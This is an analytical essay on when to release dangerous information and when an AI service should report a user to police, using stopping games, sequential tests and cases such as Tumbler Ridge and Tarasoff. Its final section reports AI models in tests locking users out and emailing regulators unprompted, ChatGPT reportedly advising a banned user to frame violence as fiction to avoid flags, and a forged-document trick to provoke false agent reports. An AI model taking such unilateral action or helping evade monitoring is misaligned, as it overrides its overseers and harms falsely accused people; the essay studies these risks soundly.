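The account holder can't see the two parts separately. At any moment, they can pay an amount M to shut out any thief for good, and the amount is the same even if there was no thief. They want to minimise the expected total of theft and this payment. The thief wants to steal as much as possible before being shut out. Both discount the future at a rate r, so later losses and gains matter less.

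Let P be the account holder's current probability that a thief exists, and λ the rate at which they expect a thief to be stealing. Over a short time,

change in P = −λ × P × (1 − P) × (change in X + λ × P × time elapsed)

The last bracket measures how much the change in the balance differs from what the account holder expected. The account holder already expects the balance to fall by λ × P per unit of time, so only a larger fall raises suspicion. The same fall is stronger evidence if λ is high, because a thief would then have a bigger effect on the balance. The P × (1 − P) factor has the same effect as in the investment model with two possible growth rates.

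The thief can influence P by stealing less. While the thief steals at the expected rate, P rises on average by λ² × P × (1 − P)² per unit of time. If the thief pauses, P falls by λ² × P² × (1 − P). The ratio of the rise to the fall is (1 − P) ÷ P, which is 99 when P is 1%. At that level of suspicion, undoing the average effect of one day's theft takes about 99 days without theft, because the account holder already expected an honest balance.

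If stopping is cheap enough, the account holder's best rule is to stop as soon as P reaches

b = (M × π × √r) ÷ (√π + 2 × M × √r)

where π is the usual 3.14. At a discount rate of 0.05, this gives:

| Cost of stopping (M) | Stop when P reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 3.96 | 79% |

The thief's best reply is to steal more slowly as suspicion grows. With M at 3, the formulas give a theft rate of 0.82 when P is 5%, 0.41 when it is 50%, and 0.25 just before the account holder stops. For scale, the random fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time.

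Above a cost of 3.96, a fixed threshold no longer works. If M is 5, for example, the formula would give a threshold of 88%. Near that threshold, the thief would slow down so much that the expected theft would be only 0.22 per unit of time. Postponing a payment of 5 saves 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per unit of time, so the account holder would rather delay stopping a little longer. The thief could predict this, so the threat to stop at 88% would not be credible, but an account holder who never stops will be robbed indefinitely.

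The account holder's solution is to stop at a random moment. With M at 5, they do nothing until P reaches about 85%. From there, the chance that they stop in the next instant rises with P, and at about 87% they stop for certain. A thief who could lose access at any moment has less reason to hold back, and so keeps stealing fast enough to make stopping worth the payment. Between those two levels of P, the expected theft is exactly 0.25 per unit of time, and the account holder is equally willing to stop or wait.

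For a holder of information, the parts correspond roughly as follows:

| In the game | For a holder |
|---|---|
| Account balance | The pattern of requests from one customer |
| Random fluctuations | Ordinary variation in what honest customers ask for |
| Theft | Information taken for harmful use |
| P at the start | The base rate |
| M | The loss from cutting off a customer who may be honest |
| Discount rate | How fast the information loses its value |

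The game fits best where access is continuous and each item does a little harm. For example, another company's AI agent that has permission to read a client's invoices might copy a few extra ones each day. The holder could watch the daily totals and end the agent's access when P reached the threshold.

The model fits the pump flaw badly. In the model, ten small thefts do ten times the harm of one, so an account holder can reasonably tolerate a 68% chance that a thief exists. When a disclosure supplies the last missing piece, most of the harm comes from that one release, and waiting for a 68% chance before stopping would be far too late. The model also makes stopping permanent, whereas the support desk can reopen an account. The account holder is uncertain how much has gone missing, while a support agent usually knows exactly what it sent but not what the customer did with it.

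Ekström and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their thief is present from the start or never, the account can't run out of money, and the account holder can only stop or do nothing. Most real account holders can do something in between, such as sending less.

### Starting small

If the agent learns little from low-stakes disclosures because attackers wait for high stakes, it can raise the stakes gradually by repeating the small test described in the discussion of waiting, with a more valuable item each time. This works only if the increases are small enough to make an attacker give up waiting.

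Suppose the attacker is using a hijacked account, and there is a 30% chance that its real owner recovers it before the next notice. Misusing the current item is better than waiting for the next one if

gain now > 0.7 × gain from the next item

So each item can be worth up to about 43% more to an attacker than the one before. A jump from 20 to 200 is too large, because waiting is worth 0.7 × 200 = 140. But the manufacturer can go from 20 to 200 in seven increases of about 39%. Waiting for the final item is then worth only 200 × 0.7^7 ≈ 16, so an attacker does better by misusing the first notice for 20.

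At the base rate of 0.5%, the schedules compare as follows, leaving out the benefit of the smaller notices and the cost of delay:

| Schedule | What attackers do | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Pump details immediately | Misuse them | 5.0 |
| Minor notice, then pump details | Wait, and 70% keep the account | 6.5 |
| Seven gradual increases | Misuse the first notice | 9.5 |

Under the gradual schedule, each attacker causes a loss of 99 instead of 990, and only honest operators still have clean records.

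These figures are optimistic. The manufacturer needs a supply of suitable items and must notice when somebody misuses one, and honest operators must go through eight releases to get what they wanted. Starting small therefore suits long relationships, such as regular security notices to the same plants. It doesn't help an operator whose pumps are under attack this week, or someone who will ask only once.

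*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) models partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other will cooperate or betray it. The partners jointly set the stakes over time. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes, and good partners are quickly distinguished from bad ones. Two good partners can make the relationship work however pessimistic they are at first. A holder therefore need not rule out a requester for ever, even on strong initial suspicion, provided the first item can be small enough, but some information can't be divided that finely.

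*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) has a model that matches the support desk more closely. An informed sender, such as a manufacturer recommending prices to a retailer, advises a receiver who may secretly want something different. After each round, the sender sees what the receiver did with the advice. If the possible conflict of interest is large and the receiver's initial reputation is poor, the stakes in the best equilibrium rise over time, at the rate that makes a biased receiver indifferent between behaving well and taking advantage. A larger possible conflict makes the first stake smaller and the later growth faster.

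Two of their assumptions don't hold for dangerous information. They assume that what the sender reveals in one round gives no information about the next, so no disclosure can complete earlier ones. They also assume that the sender benefits from communicating even with a biased receiver, and so doesn't want to expose one immediately. But the manufacturer gains nothing from keeping an attacker as a customer and would prefer to find out at the first notice.

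In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) tested whether people discover this strategy for themselves. Two anonymous players played a two-stage game. At each stage, a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The pair earned the most if both gave, but each player could earn more by keeping. There were ten tokens to divide between the stages. If four were at stake in the first stage, each player could keep 4 or give 12, then keep 6 or give 18 in the second.

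In five sessions, a computer divided the tokens at random. In three others, both players proposed a division and the computer picked one. Each session had 22 people, who played 20 games (40 in one session) with changing partners. The players' combined earnings were highest when about two thirds of the tokens were at stake in the second stage (64% with random divisions and 66% when players chose) and the rest in the first.

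Players moved towards this division with practice. In the 20-game sessions, an average of 36% started small in the first six games and 54% in the last six. In the 40-game session, the share rose from 45% to 64%. In the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs who chose their own stakes earned about 2.5 tokens (10%) more than pairs with random stakes. This may be partly because a sensible proposal reassures the other player. Players who chose very uneven divisions tended to earn less than pairs who got the same divisions from the computer.

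Andreoni and colleagues explain why the first stage can also be too small. Moving tokens to the second stage means a player gives up less by cooperating in the first and gains more by winning the partner's trust. But if almost nothing is at stake at first, cooperation reveals little about intent, because a player who plans to betray the partner later also gives up almost nothing by cooperating. The minor notice followed by the pump details has the same flaw.

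The experiment supports gradual increases in general, but a holder shouldn't copy the one-third rule. The best division maximised average earnings and allowed for some betrayal at the second stage, where a betrayed partner lost only a few tokens. The players were also students who met once, so the results may not apply to a requester who has spent three years preparing an attack.

### Releasing information to get paid

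Sellers of information also release it gradually, for a different reason. A buyer doesn't want to pay for information of uncertain value, but the seller can't demonstrate its value without disclosing it, after which the buyer has no reason to pay (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2010, early draft).

The published version of *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a firm deciding whether to hire an agent who may or may not be competent. The agent can prove competence, but a firm that has seen the whole proof no longer needs to pay for it. The agent can do best by giving away part of the information at the start and selling the rest a little at a time. The agent still gets only part of the information's value, although a third party can help the agent capture all of the available surplus.

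Here the doubt is about the seller's competence, and the buyer's intent doesn't matter. Each payment protects the seller against not being paid for the next piece, but not against misuse, and the buyer has every piece once the sale is complete. Willingness to pay isn't evidence of honesty, because a high price can drive away operators and keep attackers, as the long form does in the discussion of checks. A company that sells security research in instalments should therefore check its customers separately and not treat a history of prompt payment as a sign of good intent.

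### Should the rule be public?

The main argument for keeping the rule secret is that attackers who know it can adapt to it. This is a good argument when the rule relies on a signal that is easy to fake.

But secrecy is a weak defence for the rule as a whole. If the support desk uses a fixed secret threshold at one of 16 levels, an attacker with spare accounts can find it in four attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. The salami-slicing game is a harder test because it assumes that the thief knows the account holder's rule and can work out how suspicious the holder is. The rule is still the best reply under those assumptions. A holder should prefer rules that pass this test, since some attackers will learn the rule anyway.

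Some rules work better when they are public. Under the gradual schedule, attackers misused the first notice because they knew how long they would have to wait for the pump details. An attacker who wrongly expected the details right after the first notice would wait for them instead of misusing the notice, perhaps with a better-hidden account. Publishing the rules also lets honest operators gather the right documents in advance and complain if the manufacturer doesn't follow its own policy.

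Randomising lets an agent publish its rule without making every decision predictable. Attackers may know that 10% of requesters with clean records get the pump details, but not whether they will be among them. The agent should draw once for each requester and each flaw, and keep the result. If it drew again at every attempt, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of success.

The drawback of randomising the decision is that two honest operators with identical records can get different answers, and the one who is refused can't do anything about it. A holder can often randomise the checks instead. If the agent phones a random selection of plants before releasing anything, an unlucky operator loses an hour but can still get the details. It is probably best for most holders to publish the schedule, the limits and the fact that they make random checks, but to keep secret how much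 weight they give each easily faked signal.

### Keeping to the rule

A gradual schedule is tempting to abandon. After two clean notices, the agent may feel fairly sure of a customer and want to skip the remaining steps. But if attackers expect this, waiting for the third release is worth

0.7 × 0.7 × 200 = 98

which is much more than the 20 from misusing the first notice. They will therefore wait, and the two clean notices that reassured the agent will mean very little. An exception at the third step changes what attackers do at the first.

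Watson's two papers show that commitment matters in partnerships too. In the 2002 model, the quick separation of good and bad partners depends on sticking to the plan. The outcome is different in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), where the plan has to survive the partners' temptation to renegotiate it. The account holder with a lot to lose by stopping had a similar problem, because the threat to stop at 88% wasn't believable once that point was reached. If software closed the account automatically at 88%, the threat would be believable, and this reason for randomising would disappear.

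A commitment should still depend on how the requester behaves. Atakan and colleagues point out that a sender might not want to promise to tell the truth in every round, even if it could, because it could then no longer punish a receiver who took advantage. For the same reason, the manufacturer should promise a schedule that ends at the first misuse, rather than a date by which every customer will receive everything.

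An agent that judges each case separately can respond to facts that nobody foresaw, which a schedule cannot do. The two approaches combine well if the agent may use its judgment to slow down or refuse at any time but not to speed up. The schedule is meant to make waiting less attractive to attackers, and discretion to refuse helps with this, but discretion to speed up would make waiting more attractive.

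Emergencies are the hard case. Suppose 2% of honest requesters really do need the pump details today, and the agent skips the schedule for anyone who says so. Every attacker will then claim an emergency. Of 100,000 requesters, about 1,990 honest ones and all 500 hostile ones would use the exception, so the posterior among them would be

500 ÷ 2,490 ≈ 20%

That is twenty times the threshold for releasing the details. But it is below 26%, and up to that level the protective advice from the earlier example is better than silence. So the agent should immediately send that advice to anyone who claims an emergency. It should release the details ahead of schedule only on evidence that an attacker would struggle to fake, such as confirmation from the manufacturer's engineer at the plant.

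## Reporting a person to someone else

A support agent that decides a customer is an attacker can refuse to send the details, but this may not protect anyone, because the attacker may already know enough or try another way. The agent then has to consider telling the police or the plants at risk. A chat service also has to decide whether to report a user who writes about shooting people.

Let p now be the probability that the user will attack if nobody intervenes. Let S be the harm that a report would prevent if so, and F the harm that a report does to someone who would never have attacked. On average a report is worth

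p × S − (1 − p) × F

and silence is worth 0, so the service should report when

p > F ÷ (F + S)

Suppose an attack does harm of 10,000 and a report gives the police a 30% chance of preventing it, so S is 3,000. A false report brings officers to an innocent person's door and puts their name in a police file, which does harm of 100. The threshold is then 100 ÷ 3,100, or 3.2%. These numbers are invented, like those for the pump controller.

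| Change to the example | S | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 100 | 3.2% |
| The attack would do ten times the harm | 30,000 | 100 | 0.3% |
| A report has only a 3% chance of preventing the attack | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Officers arrive armed and sometimes hurt someone | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| The service alerts a parent instead of the police | 600 | 5 | 0.8% |

A more severe possible attack lowers both this threshold and the threshold for release, which means more reports but fewer releases.

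S is easy to overestimate. A holder that thinks "people could die" and enters the full 10,000 will get a threshold of 1%, but that assumes the police stop every attack they hear about. The police can act only on the information they receive and within the law, and sometimes they visit, find a calm person and leave.

The last row explains why it helps to have someone other than the police to tell. As Constantin reports, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have received an alert since July 2026 if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. A parent can do less than the police to stop an attack, but a mistaken alert also does much less damage, so weaker evidence can justify it. (The parent may also be the intended victim, in which case the alert could be the worst choice of all.)

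### What delay costs

Holding back a release keeps the information safe while the holder learns more. Holding back a report gives a dangerous person time.

Suppose the chat service can investigate for a week before it decides. The investigation confirms 90% of real attackers and clears 80% of innocent users. But a user who intends to attack has a 2% chance of doing so on any given day, so only 0.98^7, or 87%, will still be waiting at the end of the week. Investigating first is worth

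p × 0.87 × 0.90 × 3,000 − (1 − p) × 0.20 × 100

Comparing this with reporting at once and with dropping the case gives three zones again:

| Chance of attack per day | Length of investigation | Drop the case below | Report at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 day | 0.8% | 18% |
| 2% | 1 week | 0.8% | 11% |
| 10% | 1 day | 0.8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1 week | 1.5% | 4.5% |

If the service can investigate first, the probability of harmful intent needed to justify an immediate report rises from 3.2% to 11%, because investigating can spare most innocent users a visit from the police. Most of the advantage of investigating disappears if attackers act quickly.

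The table also separates two ideas that companies often join in the phrase "credible and imminent". Credibility affects p, while imminence mainly affects how long the holder can investigate before deciding. The police have more time to prevent an attack credibly planned for next spring than one planned for tonight, so S may be larger for the later attack. A later date does weaken the case for reporting somewhat, since people abandon plans, but a holder should count that only once, in p. A rule that also requires imminence will leave some very credible plans unreported until there is little time left to stop them.

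### Intent that forms partway

Wald's test assumes that a hostile person was hostile from the start. But a chat user may spend a year asking about homework and recipes before forming a hostile plan.

Suppose a filter classifies each week of a user's messages as ordinary or alarming. Innocent users have an alarming week 4% of the time, and users with a violent plan have one 40% of the time. An alarming week has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 4 = 10, and an ordinary week has one of 60 ÷ 96 = 0.625. After 50 ordinary weeks, Wald's running product of these ratios is about 6 in 100 billion. If the user then formed a plan, it would take 11 alarming weeks in a row to bring the product back above 1, because it would still include 50 weeks of accurate evidence from before the plan existed.

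In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for factory inspectors, who face the same problem when a machine that has worked well for months goes out of adjustment. Page's rule multiplies by each likelihood ratio as before but never lets the result fall below 1:

new score = the larger of 1 and (old score × likelihood ratio)

The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. The score can't fall below 1, so a person's innocent past can't offset later suspicious evidence. Statisticians call this method the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, because they usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which changes the floor from 1 to 0.

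The mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in the early 1960s. Let ρ be the chance that an innocent user forms a plan in any one week. Each week, the holder

1. adds the new chance to the old odds: (old odds + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)
2. multiplies the result by the likelihood ratio of the week's evidence
3. converts the odds to a posterior, and acts if it is above the threshold

Suppose the service applies all three methods only to a small group of accounts it already watches closely, where ρ is 0.1%, and that one user in this group has no plan at the start.

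| Week | Filter | Wald's product | Page's score | Shiryaev's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ordinary, like the five before | 0.06 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 7 | Alarming | 0.6 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 8 | Ordinary | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1.6% |
| 9 | Alarming | 3.7 | 63 | 15% |
| 10 | Alarming | 37 | 625 | 64% |

If an investigation takes a week and the daily risk is 2%, the service should start investigating in week 7. The posterior passes 11% in week 9, and the service should then report the user unless the investigation has already cleared them.

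Both rules are provably optimal, but for different aims. If plans form at a constant rate, Shiryaev's rule minimises a weighted sum of the chance of a false alarm and the average delay after the change. Page's rule needs no estimate of ρ, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it has the shortest worst-case average delay among rules with the same average time between false alarms. Shiryaev's rule suits reporting better when the holder has some idea of ρ, because it produces the posterior that the threshold requires. With a ρ of one in a million, closer to what a service should expect for its ordinary users, the posterior after the same ten weeks would be 0.18% instead of 64%.

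Page's floor also removes the limit that Wald's test puts on the chance of ever accusing a given innocent person. A score that keeps restarting will eventually set off an alarm for everyone. If the alarm level is 60, an innocent user sets off a false alarm at most once in 60 weeks on average, which for 100 million users could mean 1.7 million false alarms a week. A level of 100,000 brings this down to 1,000 a week. The usual approximation puts the delay in detecting a real plan at about 6 weeks for the lower level and 18 for the higher one. Tripling the delay to cut false alarms by a factor of more than 1,600 is a good tradeoff in a factory, but an attacker may need less than 18 weeks.

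### Tumbler Ridge

In the February 26, 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary described how OpenAI made the decision. An automated system detected the future attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people.

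The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that people who were at the school allege in court that officials responsible for public relations overruled these employees. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that political or public relations factors played a part. If the allegation were true, the company would have included its own embarrassment in F, where it does not belong.

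O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so a referral no longer depends on a stated target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had started working with outside experts on those criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the revision predates the attack.

The revision makes sense because many people who plan violence will not tell a chatbot everything. A user who states a target, a weapon and a date provides strong evidence of intent, but omitting one of them is weak evidence of innocence. If half of the people planning violence mentioned each detail, independently, a rule that requires all three would miss seven in eight of them.

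The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may have included at least one specific detail, a possible target. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) relays a claim by Mother Jones, which did not describe its sources, that the shooter had discussed attacking a well-known real shopping mall. The actual attack was at a home and a school, so a report about the mall would have identified the right person but given the wrong location.

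Closing an account also lowers the threshold for reporting its user if the investigation ends too. In the example, a service that keeps watching can leave a user at a posterior of 8% under investigation, because the threshold for an immediate report is 11%. If the service closes both the account and the case, it will learn nothing more and must choose between reporting now and never reporting. The threshold for that choice is 3.2%, so 8% is enough to report.

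The ban didn't end the user's access. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, so any suspicion raised by the first account didn't carry over to the second. The Canadian Press relays a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised the user, on the second account, to avoid further flags by presenting violence as fiction. Instead of banning a user, a company could keep the account open and strictly limit what the model will discuss, so that it keeps receiving evidence. But it would then be serving someone it suspects of planning murder, which is hard to defend unless a person is reading the conversations.

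The Next Web notes that nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never made one. The police already knew the attacker. The German broadcaster DW reported that officers had visited several times in response to mental health calls, and had seized weapons that were later back in the home. If OpenAI had reported the conversations, police might have kept the weapons out of the house, or they might have made one more visit with the same result.

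A single outcome is also a poor test of a reporting rule. Suppose a service leaves 1,000 accounts unreported because each has a posterior of 2%, below the 3.2% threshold. On average, 20 of those users will attack, and after each attack the decision not to report will look like an obvious mistake. Anyone who finds 20 attacks intolerable should argue for a higher S or a lower F, and accept false reports on the other 980 users. OpenAI's new criteria would have caught this user, but so would any sufficiently loose rule, so this is weak evidence that the criteria are good.

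Outsiders don't have the conversations themselves or the cases that looked similar in June 2025, and a fairer judgment requires both. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who wants documents for an investigation of how ChatGPT interacted with the attacker.

### One true case in 1,100

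Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Its filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

- 100 × 90% = 90 correct flags
- 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the filter is excellent by most standards. A probability of 0.09% is far below the threshold for a report, so a service this size can't automatically report people to the police when its filter flags them.

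It can add further stages. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false ones. The cases the reviewer keeps then go to the week-long investigation from the earlier example.

| After | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Five-minute review | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
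| Week-long investigation | 63 | 200 | 24% |

Of the 18 real cases lost in the last stage, about 11 are people who attack during the week and 7 are people the investigation wrongly clears. The service makes 263 reports, and three quarters of them are about innocent people. With the earlier values for S and F, this is still worthwhile, because the reports prevent about 19 attacks and the false ones together do as much harm as 2 attacks. The five-minute reviews take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for between four and five employees. In these reviews, strangers also read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, which the calculation leaves out.

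OpenAI describes a similar sequence in which automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read the flagged ones in context, and a limited subset gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if that investigation finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, a figure unrelated to the 263 in the example.

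The total of over 200 referrals doesn't by itself show how accurate they were. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations it came from. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI refers roughly one user in a million per quarter. Whether that is too many depends on how many users were planning violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

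OpenAI did say that its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life. If the man is innocent, F includes 54 days in a cell, which is much worse than a knock on the door. The lawyer's complaint is also a practical argument for including the model's replies in a report, because the meaning of a violent sentence can depend on whether the user or the model introduced the subject.

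Child safety reports are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many per quarter. Uploading an illegal image is itself the offence, so nobody has to predict what the user will do. That is much easier to judge than whether someone who writes about a shooting will carry it out.

### The duty to warn

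Psychotherapists have faced this decision for much longer than chat services. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley told his psychologist in 1969 that he would kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him. Officers detained the patient, found him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later the patient killed her.

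The court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have found this by professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. (The court was deciding whether the parents could sue, and made no finding that the therapists had been negligent.)

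Much of the opinion follows the threshold logic. The court accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly, but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. California required proof beyond a reasonable doubt to confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but the court saw no conflict because a warning doesn't take away the patient's liberty. In this report's terms, F is smaller for a warning than for confinement, so weaker evidence is enough. The court also held that hindsight alone can't prove negligence, and that therapists shouldn't routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them.

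Justice Clark dissented, predicting that the duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that some potentially violent people would avoid treatment, others would hide their thoughts from their therapists, and a warning would destroy the trust that therapy depends on. Clark also thought that therapists would make many false predictions, and cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court ruling led to their transfer to such hospitals, only 7 (0.7%) did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back in the following year. However, over half of the patients had agreed to stay in hospital, where care may have prevented some violence.

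The threshold formula leaves out Clark's first argument because it treats the evidence as fixed. In practice, a rule about reporting changes what people say. In the example with 263 reports, the net benefit was equal to preventing about 17 attacks. If the policy drove away people whom a conversation would have calmed, and they committed 18 attacks as a result, the policy would do more harm than good. The service would see the attacks it had helped prevent but never learn of these 18.

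Edwards (2014) tested the prediction in *Doing Their Duty* using homicide rates. US states introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which compares changes in the states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that didn't. This controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. Mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. The result held up under different versions of the model and in falsification tests, which check for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

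There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- A rise of 5% means that one homicide in 21 under these laws would not have happened without them. Therapy patients, and people who would have become patients, would have to account for a surprisingly large share of all killings.
- States don't adopt laws at random. If legislators acted after local violence had begun to rise, or if the drug trade grew at different times in different states, the model could attribute the increase to the law.
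- Later research on fixed-effects models found that they can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effect grows or fades, because early adopters then serve as a faulty comparison for late ones.
- The laws are hard to classify. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 states with statutes, some triggered by imminent danger and others by serious danger, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

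We also can't tell from a higher homicide rate whether the cause was patients staying away from therapy, saying less, or reacting badly to a warning. The majority in *Tarasoff* thought the prediction of harm to therapy was speculative, and noted that a similar prediction psychiatrists had made about an earlier ruling did not appear to have come true.

Still, the direction of Edwards's result is plausible and the stakes are high, so a service shouldn't assume that more reporting means less violence. Chatbot users have less reason than therapy patients to expect confidentiality, so reporting may deter them less from talking. But they can also leave in seconds for a rival that doesn't report, or for a model running on their own computer. People with real plans have the most reason to hide them. As they do, violent talk becomes weaker evidence of a real plan, and a growing share of reports will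 be about people who were venting or writing fiction.

A narrow rule probably limits this effect, particularly if the service explains the rule in advance. People who know that the company reports only serious and credible danger to others can still talk about anger or frightening thoughts, which they might keep to themselves if they had to guess what it reports.

### Should an AI agent report on its own?

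In 2026, Anthropic reported at least two users of its model Claude to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases, drawing on news accounts of the police and arrest reports. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as the target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a reporter he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by September 4. Six weeks after the first case, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she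 used Claude as a diary.

Both users had named a target and a weapon, so even a strict rule would probably have led to a report. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic was also a possible victim, which made silence harder to justify but gave the company a stake in the decision. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides, how fast, or by what threshold, but doesn't object to either report.

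In both cases, people decided to make the report. An AI agent with access to email could report someone without a person deciding to, and some models have tried. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes tests in which the model had access to a company's systems, was told to take initiative, and discovered serious wrongdoing, such as falsified clinical trial data. It often acted boldly, for example by locking users out or emailing regulators and journalists. In October 2025, Anthropic described further tests with Petri, its automated auditing tool. Models sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy or clean water in the ocean. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that telling models to act morally substantially raised the rate of reporting, while giving them a harder task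 or more alternative tools lowered it.

These results are a bad sign for p. A good reporter responds to the strength of the evidence and the size of the harm, but the models responded partly to the wording of their instructions and to how closely the situation resembled a whistleblower story. Newer models may judge better. The tests used invented companies, so they can't show how often a model would wrongly accuse real people.

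Anthropic currently asks Claude, in its constitution, to more or less rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. The company accepts that such a report could be justified in principle, but thinks that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude can still object or refuse to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, lists whistleblowing among the aims that a model must not adopt for itself.

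A good argument for letting agents report people is that they can act at once, at any hour, and a manager who worries about headlines can't overrule them. If the plaintiffs are right about Tumbler Ridge, the people in charge failed there. But a model repeats its mistakes everywhere it is used. At the filter's false-flag rate of 0.1%, agents serving 100 million people would send the police 100,000 false reports, and officers would soon stop reading them.

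An agent is also easier than a person to trick into making a false report. Suppose someone plants a forged confession in a folder that a company's agent will search. The agent can't phone a colleague of the accused, while a human investigator could at least ask where the file came from. If the agent reports the confession, the forger gets the police to visit an enemy without making a false statement to an officer.

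Referring the case to a person inside the company avoids most of these problems, because a mistaken referral does little harm. In the 100-million-user example, the process produces a net benefit of about 170,000 from about 100,000 flags, or 1.7 per flag. A five-minute review is worth doing if the reviewer's time is worth less than that, even though 1,099 of every 1,100 flags are false alarms. The agent can therefore refer on very weak evidence. It should pass on the full conversation, including its own replies, and separate what it saw from what it inferred.

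When an agent works for the person it suspects, an internal referral should go to someone that person doesn't control. For example, an agent that discovers fraud by a finance director shouldn't send its concerns to that director. Before installing the agent, a company can authorise such reports by naming an audit committee or an outside lawyer to receive them.

The remaining drawback is delay. If attackers have a 2% chance of acting each day, waiting from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning means a report prevents about 7% less harm than an immediate one would. At 10% a day, it prevents about a third less. Having a reviewer on duty at weekends would avoid most of this loss without giving the agent the power to call the police.

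## Judging whether a disclosure rule works

Counting attacks is a slow way for a support desk to tell whether changing its disclosure rule helped. Suppose a good rule lets one attacker a year get the details of the pump flaw, a bad rule lets two, and the manufacturer traces one attack in five back to a release. The probability of three years without a traced attack is then 55% under the good rule and 30% under the bad one, so a clean record is less than twice as likely under the good rule.

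Sound decisions can also turn out badly, as with the 1,000 unreported accounts. For this reason, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to test decision makers, warns that scoring people by outcomes requires strong assumptions, such as that they had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the agent refuses a request, nobody finds out what the requester would have done with the details. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so past decisions determine which outcomes are available for judging a new rule. Medical researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*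 (2026). Doctors know for certain who has a disease only among the patients they chose to test.

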